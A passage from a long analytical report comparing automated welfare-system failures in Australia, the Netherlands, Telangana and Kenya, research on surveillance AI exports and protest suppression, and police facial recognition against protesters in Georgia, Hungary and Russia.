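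The means test was still in use in late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), an article by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. President William Ruto told parliament that month that 33.7 million people had registered. Registration is a poor measure of success, however, because the authority's report for the period to March 2026 lists 16.8 million principal members but only 4.78 million active contributors. Unaffordable premiums are one likely reason for the gap, though irregular incomes and distrust of the authority may also contribute. In November, allAfrica reported, the authority began a month of door-to-door visits to register people and check their contributions. In July the president had announced a plan to abandon means-tested funding for university students. Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance, according to allAfrica,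 but the government has kept the health formula.

### Speed, repair and money

Strong institutions did not keep the Australian and Dutch failures brief. Robodebt lasted 52 months, and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule lasted most of a decade. In Telangana, the Supreme Court's order came about six years after the software arrived. Kenya's formula has been in use for just over two years. Robodebt was also still running at that age, in the second half of 2017, despite adverse tribunal rulings, contrary legal advice and an Ombudsman's investigation. A Kenyan court ordered fairer means testing about 18 months after the launch, sooner than any court in the other three countries imposed a general remedy.

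Four cases are too few for a meaningful average, and the Kenyan duration is only a minimum, since the formula may outlast Robodebt. Detection bias also affects the choice of cases, none of which comes from a country without independent courts or a free press. Still, the delays came at different points. In Australia and the Netherlands, most of the time passed before a court with general authority rejected the practice, and the government then complied within weeks or months. In Telangana and Kenya, courts issued orders but the software stayed in use. Strong institutions seem to have shortened the time between a ruling and a change in practice, but to have done little about the years before the ruling.

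Those early years were long in both rich countries because the people affected had little money and each had only a modest sum at stake, so few could afford to take a case beyond the first level of appeal. In the Robodebt class action, the victims' law firm worked without a guaranteed fee and agreed to cover the other side's costs if it lost. Justice Murphy doubted that the case could have gone ahead otherwise.

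The four cases differ much more in the remedies governments provided than in how quickly they responded. Australia refunded the money and has also agreed to pay A$587 million in two settlements. The Netherlands pays each victim at least €30,000. Telangana restored some ration cards without back payment, and Kenya has announced no general refund of excessive premiums.

Wealth explains part of this gap. Paying €30,000 to each of the 15,471 families in Telangana would cost about €464 million, which no Indian state would be likely to spend on this. Replacing only the value of the missing food would cost far less. Bee and her husband were entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40. Over six years, the subsidy they lost was worth about 34,000 rupees. For 15,471 such households, the total is about 520 million rupees, or US$6.3 million,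 and perhaps two or three times as much if most families are larger. Posidex advertises that its software can save a state "a few hundred crores every year", or several billion rupees. The state could therefore have funded basic back payments from a fraction of one year's claimed savings, but it had no court or legislature that would make it do so.

A government's wealth has more influence on the errors themselves. Kenya predicts incomes because it has no records of most people's earnings, and better records would take years to build. Telangana matches names because its databases lack a shared identifier. The two rich governments, Australia and the Netherlands, had the means to avoid the harm but chose a cheaper or harsher method. Australia could have asked employers for fortnightly pay records, and the Dutch authority knew from its own files how small many of the missing contributions were.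 Refunds would also be harder to arrange in Kenya than in Telangana, because the authority would first have to find out what each household actually earned.

The table sets out the four cases side by side.

| | Australia | Netherlands | Telangana | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software computed | Average fortnightly income from tax records | Risk score for childcare benefit applications | Matches between people and records in up to 30 databases | Predicted household income from 43 variables |
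| Main source of harm | Irregular earnings look like undeclared income | Citizenship as a risk factor; full repayment for small gaps | Similar names; officials trusted the match | Predictions pull the poor up and the rich down |
| Who noticed | Recipients, tribunals, government lawyers | Parents, lawyers, ombudsman, reporters, two legislators | Families, a charity, reporters | Consultants before launch; reporters, with the Ombudsman's help |
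| How long it ran | July 2015 to November 2019 | Risk model from 2013 to about 2020; strict rule until October 2019 | From 2016; field verification ordered in April 2022 | Since October 2024; still in use in November 2026 |
| Who intervened | Federal Court test cases | Council of State, after press and parliamentary pressure | Supreme Court, for the cancelled cards only | High Court, which left the scheme running |
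| Repair | Refunds, then A$112 million and A$475 million | At least €30,000 per recognised victim | 15,471 approvals by July 2022; no back payment | Individual appeals; no general refund |

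## Which governments buy surveillance AI, and whether it reduces protest

Most of the harm in the Australian, Dutch, Indian and Kenyan welfare systems began as error. With surveillance AI, the greater fear is misuse, which the deterrence model predicts will be more common where officials run little risk of punishment. Misuse is hard to observe because police rarely disclose that they have searched a crowd for critics. Researchers have therefore studied what they can count, mainly sales of the technology and protests before and after a purchase.

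Having surveillance AI does not distinguish one kind of government from another. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* cites a count by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that government agencies in 78 countries use facial recognition.

### Sales between countries

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, compiles 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from sellers in 36 countries to buyers in 136. They started with 1,300 references that the political scientist Steven Feldstein had gathered from public sources for a 2019 index. The index covered four kinds of system, including facial recognition and "smart city" networks, which send live data from thousands of urban sensors to the authorities (Feldstein 2022, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*).

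Only 313 of the references described a sale. The economists then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the index, and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each text, and research assistants checked the entries. To test the software, they read all 206 documents about Google that it had rejected and found only two missed sales.

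Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies made an average of 18.2 import deals each, compared with 8.5 for weak democracies and autocracies. The study separates the two groups by Polity score, a common rating of how democratic a country is. Strong democracies are richer and import more of most advanced goods, and a few heavy buyers raise their average. The count also includes sales to private companies but leaves out purchases from domestic suppliers, such as a Chinese police force buying from a Chinese firm.

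To allow for these differences, Beraja and colleagues used trade in other advanced goods, such as robots and genomic equipment, as a benchmark. For each seller, buyer and type of product, they recorded whether any trade took place. They then estimated how much the probability of trade differed between the two groups of buyers, holding national income and distance constant. The table shows the results in percentage points. The last column is the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

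| Seller | Gap for other advanced goods | Gap for surveillance AI | Difference between the gaps | Plausible range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | −3.8 | −0.5 | +3.3 | +1.9 to +4.7 |
| China | −0.4 | +21.8 | +22.2 | +2 to +42 |
| United States | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −17 to +14 |

A negative gap means that weak democracies and autocracies are less likely to buy than strong democracies. In the first row, they are 3.8 points less likely to import a given type of advanced good from a given country, but only 0.5 points less likely to import surveillance AI. The 3.3-point difference is their relative tilt towards surveillance. Even after adjustment, they are about as likely as strong democracies to import surveillance AI, but less likely to import other advanced technology.

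At the same income and distance from China, a weak democracy or autocracy is about 22 percentage points more likely than a strong democracy to buy Chinese surveillance AI, although China sells other advanced goods to both groups almost equally. This estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could be quite small. American exports show no detectable gap, but the data could not rule out a moderate one in either direction. In a joint analysis of both exporters, China's gap was 32 points larger than the American one, with a standard error of 10, so the difference between the two exporters is clearer than either gap alone.

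China is still a minority supplier to weak democracies and autocracies, accounting for an average of 2.2 of their 8.5 import deals. A policy aimed only at Chinese vendors would therefore miss about three-quarters of those deals.

American firms' withdrawal from these markets does not seem to explain China's tilt. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have published policies restricting such sales, but the first appeared in 2018. In the deals up to 2017, American exports already leaned towards strong democracies by 23 points, and China's leaned the other way by about 17. Chinese aid does not explain the tilt either, since countries that received more of it were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidises these exports or whether its firms just make products that suit political control.

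Governments may also buy surveillance AI for ordinary reasons. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) criticises research for concentrating on China's ambitions and neglecting local demand, which depends on price, availability and security needs. Regime type is also just one of several strong predictors of imports. When Beraja and colleagues repeated their analysis of Chinese exports with 167 other national characteristics, they found that a few, such as a large labour force or high energy production, were also associated with large differences in surveillance AI imports.

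### Purchases in years of unrest

The timing of purchases is better evidence of motive, because a government that wants cameras for traffic management has no more reason to buy them in a year of protests than in any other year. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They compared each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences in press attention between countries do not distort the result.

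In weak democracies and autocracies, a rise of one standard deviation in unrest increased the chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI in the same year by about 7 percentage points. The estimate rises to between 9 and 10 points after accounting for each country's own trend over time, but its plausible range then runs from almost zero to nearly 19. Purchases were not unusually high two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, while Chinese investment in infrastructure did not respond to unrest. These results are consistent with governments buying tools of control.

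The measure of unrest is very broad. Its more than 18 million events include sanctions, investigations and expressions of disapproval. It also shows more unrest in the average strong democracy than in the average weak democracy or autocracy, probably because of where reporters work more than where people are angry. A burst of foreign press attention could create a false link between unrest and camera purchases, because reporters who come to cover protests may also uncover a camera contract. But then unrest should also be linked to purchases from American sellers and to purchases by strong democracies. Beraja and colleagues found neither link, so press attention is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

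Weak democracies and autocracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also had larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s. Purchases from American firms were associated with a similar but less certain decline. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control, in which case blocking the sale might change little.

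They also found that one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

### Missing deals and newer counts from Africa

Company announcements are an incomplete record. According to *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of China's technology transfers, Huawei's Safe City systems had reached 700 cities in more than 100 countries by 2019. Beraja and colleagues found only 250 deals for all Chinese exporters up to 2021. Many sales have probably gone unrecorded, although the two figures are compatible because one deal can cover many cities.

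Omissions matter most if they differ between sellers. American companies may not announce some sales to autocracies because they fear bad publicity at home. If so, the data would understate how much American exports tilt toward autocracies. Beraja and colleagues point out that American firms have announced deals with Kuwait, and they found similar results when they compared China with all other exporters except the United States. That comparison supports the finding that China is unusual, but it cannot show whether the American figure is right.

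Newer figures for Africa come from a March 2026 report by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* lists the countries the report covers: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that together they have spent more than US$2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking, including more than US$470 million by Nigeria. Chinese companies supplied all 11, according to the South China Morning Post. The researchers set out to map Chinese systems, so this result is expected and does not show China's share of the African market.

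*China’s Smart Cities in Africa*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists nine African countries with Chinese-backed smart city surveillance. Five of them (Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa) are not among the IDS countries, so the two lists together cover at least 16 countries. Neither list is complete. Several of the countries hold competitive elections, so autocracies are not the only buyers of these systems.

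### Facial recognition and protest in China

It is harder to tell whether the technology reduces protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison of cities would show more facial recognition where there is more protest, even if the technology worked well.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using Chinese data in *AI-tocracy*. They took 9,267 local protests, public demands and threats from GDELT for 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies, such as local police departments, and facial recognition firms. One police contract in Heilongjiang Province required a system that covered at least 30 million people. The study compared prefectures, administrative areas with about four million inhabitants on average, from one quarter to the next.

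Unrest led police to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police facial recognition contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or about 0.7 extra contracts compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture per quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

#### How weather separates cause from effect

A factory closure might cause protests and also change the local police budget, which would make the link between protest and purchases misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects protest but is outside the control of both police and protesters. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may keep residents of one prefecture at home while the next prefecture stays dry.

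The researchers took 18 weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether unrest was occurring elsewhere that day. The result is a score for how favourable the weather was to protest. When they used only the variation in unrest that this score predicts, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, which suggests that the weather was not affecting police budgets directly.

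The same score shows whether facial recognition weakens protest. If the technology works, favourable weather should lead to less additional unrest where police have already bought a lot of it. The model is

unrest = a × weather + b × AI stock + c × (weather × AI stock) + other factors,

where AI stock is the number of police facial recognition contracts accumulated up to the previous quarter. All three variables are in standard deviations from their averages. The estimates are a = 0.92, b = −0.008 and c = −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock, weather one standard deviation more favourable than usual raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation above average, the rise is 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or about a quarter less.

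This reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half, though estimates with further controls are slightly larger and more certain. Facial recognition and cameras bought together had a stronger effect and cut the influence of the weather by more than half. Cameras without facial recognition had no detectable effect.

Because b is close to zero, prefectures with more facial recognition had about as much unrest as others in average weather. The study shows that unrest rises less in these prefectures when conditions favour it, but does not show a general fall in protest. The technology may still have suppressed some unrest in average weather, since police buy more of it where they expect unrest, and those places might have had more unrest without it.

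#### Checks and remaining doubts

Well-run local governments might both buy more AI of every kind and have fewer protests. To test this explanation, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with facial recognition that banks, hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought. The estimated effect was about a fifth as large as for police purchases and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports the view that police use drives the result, although the two estimates' margins of error overlap. Past unrest did not weaken the effect of weather on protest either, and the main result hardly changed when they accounted for police hiring.

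Police may still have also expanded other methods, such as paid informants, which do not appear in procurement records. Part of the measured fall in unrest could also reflect less news coverage, either because of censorship or because facial recognition helps police disperse gatherings before anyone reports them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. Their counts also resembled those from Radio Free Asia, which is outside Beijing's control. This makes censorship a less likely explanation, but small gatherings that police break up within minutes may not appear in any source.

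A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. A government that needs fewer officers on the street depends less on their willingness to confront a crowd.

Police demand also helped the suppliers. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. This may partly explain why Chinese firms are so prominent in the international trade. However, the researchers inferred the political motive for these contracts from their timing.

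Beraja and colleagues conclude that facial recognition is one component of the Chinese state's coercive power. They do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression.

### Online repression in other autocracies

No comparable study isolates the effect of facial recognition across many countries. The nearest evidence concerns control of the internet. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) uses V-Dem's expert ratings for 2001 to 2017 to build an index from six practices, such as monitoring social media, filtering websites and shutting down the internet. The index does not measure cameras or facial recognition.

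In the average year, an autocracy had a 58% chance of at least one anti-government protest with 50 or more participants. When a government raised its digital repression by one point on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance in the following year fell by a modest 4 to 6 percentage points. This estimate lacks anything like the Chinese weather test to separate cause from effect. An internet shutdown can also keep news of a protest from reaching the reporters whose articles the protest data are based on.

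Cambodia shows why evidence from a single country is hard to interpret. After a fraudulent election in 2013, its government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and created a unit to monitor online criticism. The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also used brute force against the demonstrators, and these numbers don't show which measure had the greater effect.

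Fewer protests did not clearly lead to longer rule. Autocracies with more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, compared with a normal risk of just under 4%. But this result disappeared under some statistical methods, and when Frantz and colleagues compared the same regime over time, they found no clear effect on survival.

### Whether surveillance replaces violence

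A government that can identify organisers early may have less need to shoot at crowds. If so, surveillance would replace some physical violence, and a ban on the technology could lead to more people being shot. Alternatively, surveillance may make violence easier to use by helping the security services identify people to arrest and torture.

Frantz and colleagues tested these possibilities by comparing yearly changes in digital repression with those in torture and political killings, and found that the two rose together. Increases in digital repression helped predict later violence, but violence did not predict later digital repression. This favours the view that surveillance helps governments commit violence. However, V-Dem's experts supplied the main ratings for both repression and violence, and an expert who hears of a crackdown may give the government worse ratings on both.

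Egyptian authorities put spyware on dissidents' phones to read their messages and trace their contacts. By 2019 this had led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures. *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) notes that Egypt had seen no movement like the Arab Spring for ten years, and suggests that preventive repression is part of the reason.

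Anita Gohdes's book *Repression in the Digital Age* helps to reconcile the two views by distinguishing between kinds of government violence. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, online surveillance lets security forces choose targets more selectively, while internet shutdowns accompany larger and less discriminate violence. The evidence comes from Syria, Iran and a global comparison, according to the University of Copenhagen's *CPH Tech Policy Brief 8*. Surveillance could therefore reduce random shootings while increasing the torture of organisers.

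Selective repression is also harder for accountability institutions to detect. The arrest of one organiser the night before a march may have no witnesses outside the family, while a massacre in a public square has thousands. In a country with a weak press, part of any apparent fall in violence may be due to cases going undetected.

### Why the Chinese results may not apply elsewhere

A government may buy a system that does not work or that police do not use against protesters. Such a system needs photographs, staff and reliable electricity, all of which Chinese police have. Cameras alone had no effect, which suggests that hardware achieves little without these other resources.

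African governments buy surveillance cameras on a much smaller scale than Chinese prefectures do. A typical African purchase covers 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. The average Chinese prefecture in the *AI-tocracy* data bought about 2,100 in one quarter. One such African contract, often for a whole capital city, therefore provides roughly as many cameras as an average Chinese prefecture added in three to seven months.

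Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026) reports that the IDS researchers found no compelling evidence that the African systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime. Low capacity may be one reason. Governments may also have had other priorities, since the researchers concluded that, where legal oversight was inadequate, governments often used the systems against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. Tracking these people requires much less capacity than monitoring a whole city. To follow 50 known activists, the police need their photographs and a few cameras near where they meet.

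Even a system that rarely identifies anyone may discourage people from protesting if they believe it works. Tony Roberts, who co-edited the IDS report, warns of this chilling effect. The Chinese finding on cameras alone is some evidence against it, but people in prefectures with many cameras may have known from experience what the police could do with them. Citizens of a country with a new and secretive system lack that experience. The IDS researchers also judge that none of the 11 African countries offers adequate redress to people the police have wrongly watched.

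## Facial recognition at protests in Georgia, Hungary, Russia and Britain

Court cases, tender documents and interviews from Georgia, Hungary, Russia and Britain help show what happens to people after a police camera records them in a crowd, which counts of contracts and protests do not show. Police in all four countries have had access to facial recognition, and all four governments signed the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects privacy and peaceful assembly. Georgia has the fullest record of the steps between being recorded and being punished.

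### How software puts a name to a face

Facial recognition software uses a neural network to convert each face into a string of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. To identify someone, the software compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. It reports a possible match when the score is above a set level, called the match threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, but the software then misses more of the people the police want to find.

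In a live search, the software compares faces from a camera feed with a watchlist of photographs that the police have chosen in advance, and officers can stop a matching person on the spot. In a retrospective search, an operator takes a face from recorded footage and runs it against a database, which may hold the identity photographs of a whole population. The software returns the closest candidates, and the operator decides whether one of them is the right person. A search of identity photographs can therefore identify people the police had not put on a watchlist, even months after the event.

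Searching a larger database produces more false matches. If the software has a probability f of confusing a person with one particular stranger, a search of N strangers' photographs has a probability of about Nf of giving at least one false match, as long as Nf is small. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested live facial recognition for two British police forces in 2023. At one common threshold, a passer-by had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of a false match against a watchlist of 1,000 people, and 1 in 6,000 against a watchlist of 10,000. f was therefore about 1 in 60 million. At the same threshold, a search of 3 million identity photographs would produce a false match for about one face in 20, and probably more with blurred footage taken at night.

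Many of these false matches would do no harm, because the right person is usually in the identity database too and should get the highest score. But an operator still has to compare the candidates carefully, and someone has to be able to question the operator's choice.

### Georgia: from the camera to the frozen bank account

Mass protests began in Georgia after a disputed parliamentary election in October 2024 and the government's decision the following month to suspend talks on joining the European Union. Police responded with water cannon, rubber bullets and beatings. They detained at least 486 people in November and December, and the Public Defender's Office recorded 282 cases of physical abuse. The crowds kept returning to Rustaveli Avenue, outside the parliament in Tbilisi, and protesters then began to receive summonses and fines.

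#### Polyface and the cameras

The Ministry of Internal Affairs bought its facial recognition system, Polyface, in 2013 from Papillon, a Moscow company now sanctioned by the United States, Switzerland, Japan and Ukraine. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation based on tender documents, camera footage and interviews, reports six contracts since then. The first included watchlist alerts. A 2018 contract allowed 30 operators to search at once, and a later one removed the limit. AlgorithmWatch gives both 2024 and 2025 as the date of that change, perhaps because the ministry obtained a perpetual licence in October 2024 and received the newest version in June 2025.

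The mass identifications were well under way by June 2025, so the newest version of the software cannot have made them possible. Georgian Dream had governed since 2012 and had owned the software for most of that time. Demonstrators were so unused to being identified this way that they did not at first understand how the police had found them. The case fits the deterrence model's prediction that officials can put an existing system to a new use without any change in the technology.

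In April 2026 the ministry operated 9,822 cameras, according to *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026) by the Democracy Research Institute, a Georgian non-profit. Of these, 2,589 read licence plates and 7,233 were general-purpose cameras, some of which may not feed the face-matching software. After the protests began, police units and the city of Tbilisi spent about US$1.2 million on cameras and licences, including 251 cameras with built-in facial recognition from the Chinese company Dahua. The institute found that cameras in Tbilisi cluster around the places where protesters gather and march.

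Polyface can scan a crowd without an operator, holding each face on screen for a few seconds until it has a usable image. An operator can also take control of a camera, zoom in on one person and search for that face. To find a name, the system searches civil registry photographs through a government database called the Unified Information Bank. In 2024 the ministry also asked for a function to search images taken from social media.

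AlgorithmWatch inferred how the police use these functions by comparing the contracts with the movement of cameras in leaked clips and other footage it obtained. The ministry has not published a log of searches, so the evidence linking Polyface to any particular fine is usually circumstantial. Officers could have recognised some well-known activists by eye, but they are much less likely to have identified people with no public profile that way.

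#### Fines that arrive weeks later

In December 2024, Georgia's parliament raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari, or about US$1,850. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025) puts the average monthly income at 2,212 lari, so a single fine was more than two months' average income.

In mid-March 2025, a Tbilisi court called Nino, a university lecturer, about a protest two and a half months earlier. AlgorithmWatch changed her name for her safety. At the hearing, she saw footage of herself trying to cross a road while other people approached from the opposite side. The court fined her 5,000 lari for starting a blockade but never sent her the penalty notice. Five months later, she found her bank accounts frozen. She raised the money from supporters and could use the accounts again several weeks later.

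The delay makes the punishment heavier because fines accumulate before the first notice arrives. A demonstrator fined on the spot knows the penalty after one evening and can decide whether to come back. Suppose that the police identify and fine a participant on one evening in five, and that the first notice takes ten weeks. Someone who attends five evenings a week will have attended 50 times by then and can expect ten fines, or 50,000 lari. In a real case, courts fined Gota Chanturia, a teacher, 365,000 lari for 73 alleged road blockades, which is almost 14 years of average income. Chanturia's father accumulated about 70 similar fines.

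The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association counted at least 2 million lari in fines by March 2025, equivalent to 400 fines at the new rate of 5,000 lari. No reliable later total exists, because the ministry publishes few statistics. Human Rights Watch reported in December 2025 that local groups had documented thousands of protest-related fines. At the new rate, every thousand fines would total 5 million lari.

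#### What the courts accepted

Defence lawyers told Human Rights Watch that courts never questioned the officers who claimed to have identified protesters from footage. Nika Simonishvili, a lawyer in dozens of these cases, learned of the facial recognition software when a prosecutor let slip that "we use Artificial Intelligence". A colleague told the prosecutor to be quiet, and the prosecutor then called it a special program. A defendant who does not know that software made the match cannot ask what the similarity score was, which other candidates the software returned or how the operator chose between them.

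Georgian law treats most of these cases as administrative offences, so defendants lack the protections of a criminal trial even though they face comparable penalties. *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights* (Grzebyk, 2026), a fact-finding report for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, recommended changing the procedure so that courts cannot order detention on police testimony alone. The legal authority for the face matching comes from ministerial orders, according to the Democracy Research Institute. The data protection authority did not act on requests to examine it, and parliament has since abolished that authority.

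Better evidence rules would have helped people the software misidentified, but many of the known disputes were about conduct rather than identity. Nino was the woman in the video, but she objected that crossing a road is not the same as blocking it. Chanturia's father received fines for standing on a road that the police had already closed. Even with a perfect match, the court would still have had to decide whether the conduct was an offence and whether the fine was proportionate, and lawyers in dozens of cases said that judges considered neither question carefully.

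#### What kept people away

AlgorithmWatch concludes that surveillance broke the protest movement when force could not. Its interviews are strong evidence that fear of the cameras kept some people at home, but they do not separate the effect of that fear from the effects of several other measures the government introduced at almost the same time.

| Date | Measure affecting protesters |
|---|---|
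| December 2024 | Fines of 5,000 lari for blocking entrances or wearing masks, among other acts; preventive detention for up to 48 hours |
| February 2025 | Maximum detention for administrative offences rises from 15 to 60 days |
| July 2025 | Automatic detention of 30 to 60 days for a further minor assembly offence if earlier fines are unpaid |
| October 2025 | Up to two years in prison for repeatedly blocking a road or wearing a mask, and up to four for organisers |

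The authorities also seized the accounts of the funds that had been paying protesters' fines. Until then, Elene, a researcher who monitored protest footage, had seen a fine as "almost like a badge". Afterwards, some people took out loans. Nino remembers that far fewer people came out once the funds were gone. Shako, a civil servant with three young children, stopped protesting after blocking a road became a crime and he heard that cameras were identifying people. Tamuna, a student, changed her route, then covered her face, then stayed away after the government criminalised face coverings too.

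These accounts suggest that the measures reinforced one another. The expected fine for an evening's protest is the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. Suppose that facial recognition raised the probability from 1% to 20%. With the old fine of 500 lari, the expected fine would rise from 5 to 100 lari. With the tenfold increase to 5,000 lari but no facial recognition, it would rise from 5 to 50 lari. Both changes together would raise it to 1,000 lari, and this total can't be divided between them because each multiplies the effect of the other. A mask ban raises the probability further by making faces visible, and seizing the support funds makes protesters pay the whole fine themselves.

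Fatigue must also have reduced the crowds, as it does in most long protests. But in June 2026, after more than 580 days, hundreds and perhaps thousands of people still gathered on Rustaveli Avenue every evening. Luka, a winemaker with three fines, was among those who kept protesting. He routes his money through someone else's bank account so that the state cannot freeze it.

### Hungary: a broad power and no fines in Budapest

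Hungary's parliament gave police a similar tool in March 2025. It banned assemblies that portray homosexuality or gender transition in ways forbidden by a 2021 law on content accessible to children, which in practice meant Pride marches. Participants in a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500), as bne IntelliNews reported in *Opposition lights smoke flares, sings Soviet anthem in parliament*.

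The same package widened police use of facial recognition, which had been limited to infractions punishable by custody. According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, police could now use it for any infraction, even jaywalking, and parliament adopted the change in a single day.

Police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but it drew a record crowd. ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civil liberties, estimates the crowd at 200,000 to 300,000 people in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, while the organisers estimate 350,000 to 400,000. ECNL also reports that people spotted facial recognition vans there and at the Pride march in Pécs that October. The presence of a van does not show that police matched anyone's face or kept the images. The authorities did not fine participants in the Budapest march or take any other action against them, according to *Pride betiltás* (2025), a legal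 guide from TASZ, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union.

One reason may be the size of the crowd. Software can identify a face in seconds, but fining 200,000 people would have required 200,000 files and possibly led to as many objections, less than a year before an election. The Georgian police faced a smaller crowd that came back every evening, so they had time to work through it. Hungarian prosecutors concentrated on the organisers, including the mayor of Budapest, whom they could identify without software.

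#### After the change of government

In the election of 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Viktor Orbán's government and won 141 of 199 seats. Nine days later, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary's 2021 content law violated EU law. *Hungary* (Wahl, 2026) describes the judgment as the first in which the court found a breach of the EU's fundamental values. The judgment concerned the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender identities to minors in schools, the media and advertising, and did not decide whether Hungarian police may use facial recognition at a protest.

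The judgment still affected the assembly ban, because the ban refers to the 2021 law. Prosecutors dropped their charges against the organisers on 4 June, and police accepted the notice for a Budapest march on 27 June. The police did not explain why they treated it differently from the march they had banned. In *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (Czene, 2026), Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, said the police could have cited the EU judgment. Because they gave no reason, he suspected that they had followed political wishes in both years.

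The rules were still in force that month, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). Six civic organisations asked the government to restore the earlier limits on facial recognition and then consult the public about which offences are serious enough to justify it. RTL reported in *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026) that Magyar said the government was ready to amend the law if civic groups considered this necessary.

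On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the 2021 law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) mentions no change to the assembly ban or to police facial recognition. The ban probably prohibits little now, since it depended on the removed provisions. Police can still use facial recognition for any infraction unless parliament has separately repealed that power, which does not depend on those provisions.

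The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyulekezesi joggal kapcsolatos jogszabaly modositasi javaslatok* (2026) points out that attending a banned assembly was already an infraction before 2025 and would remain one if parliament repealed the penalties it added for Pride. A future government that banned some other demonstration could therefore use facial recognition to identify the people who attended.

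### Russia: a judgment without a government to obey it

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. Glukhin said officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration using a "quickly assembled object".

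Glukhin could not prove how the police had found him. Russian law did not require them to record their use of facial recognition or to give him access to any such record. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his claim that they had used it, partly because the government did not clearly deny it and offered no other explanation for the quick identification. This approach to evidence would help many Georgian defendants, who face the same secrecy, because the state's failure to keep records would weaken its own case rather than theirs.

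The court found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. The demonstration was peaceful and had endangered nobody, so the police had no pressing need for such an intrusive method. The court considered that live facial recognition required an especially strong justification, but it did not forbid using the technology for serious crime.

The European Court of Human Rights awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages. Its parent organisation, the Council of Europe, had expelled Russia in March 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The court could still rule on earlier events, and international law required Russia to comply. But in June 2022 Russia had passed a law against enforcing judgments that took effect after 15 March of that year. Glukhin's came more than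 a year after that date, so no Russian official had a domestic duty to carry it out.

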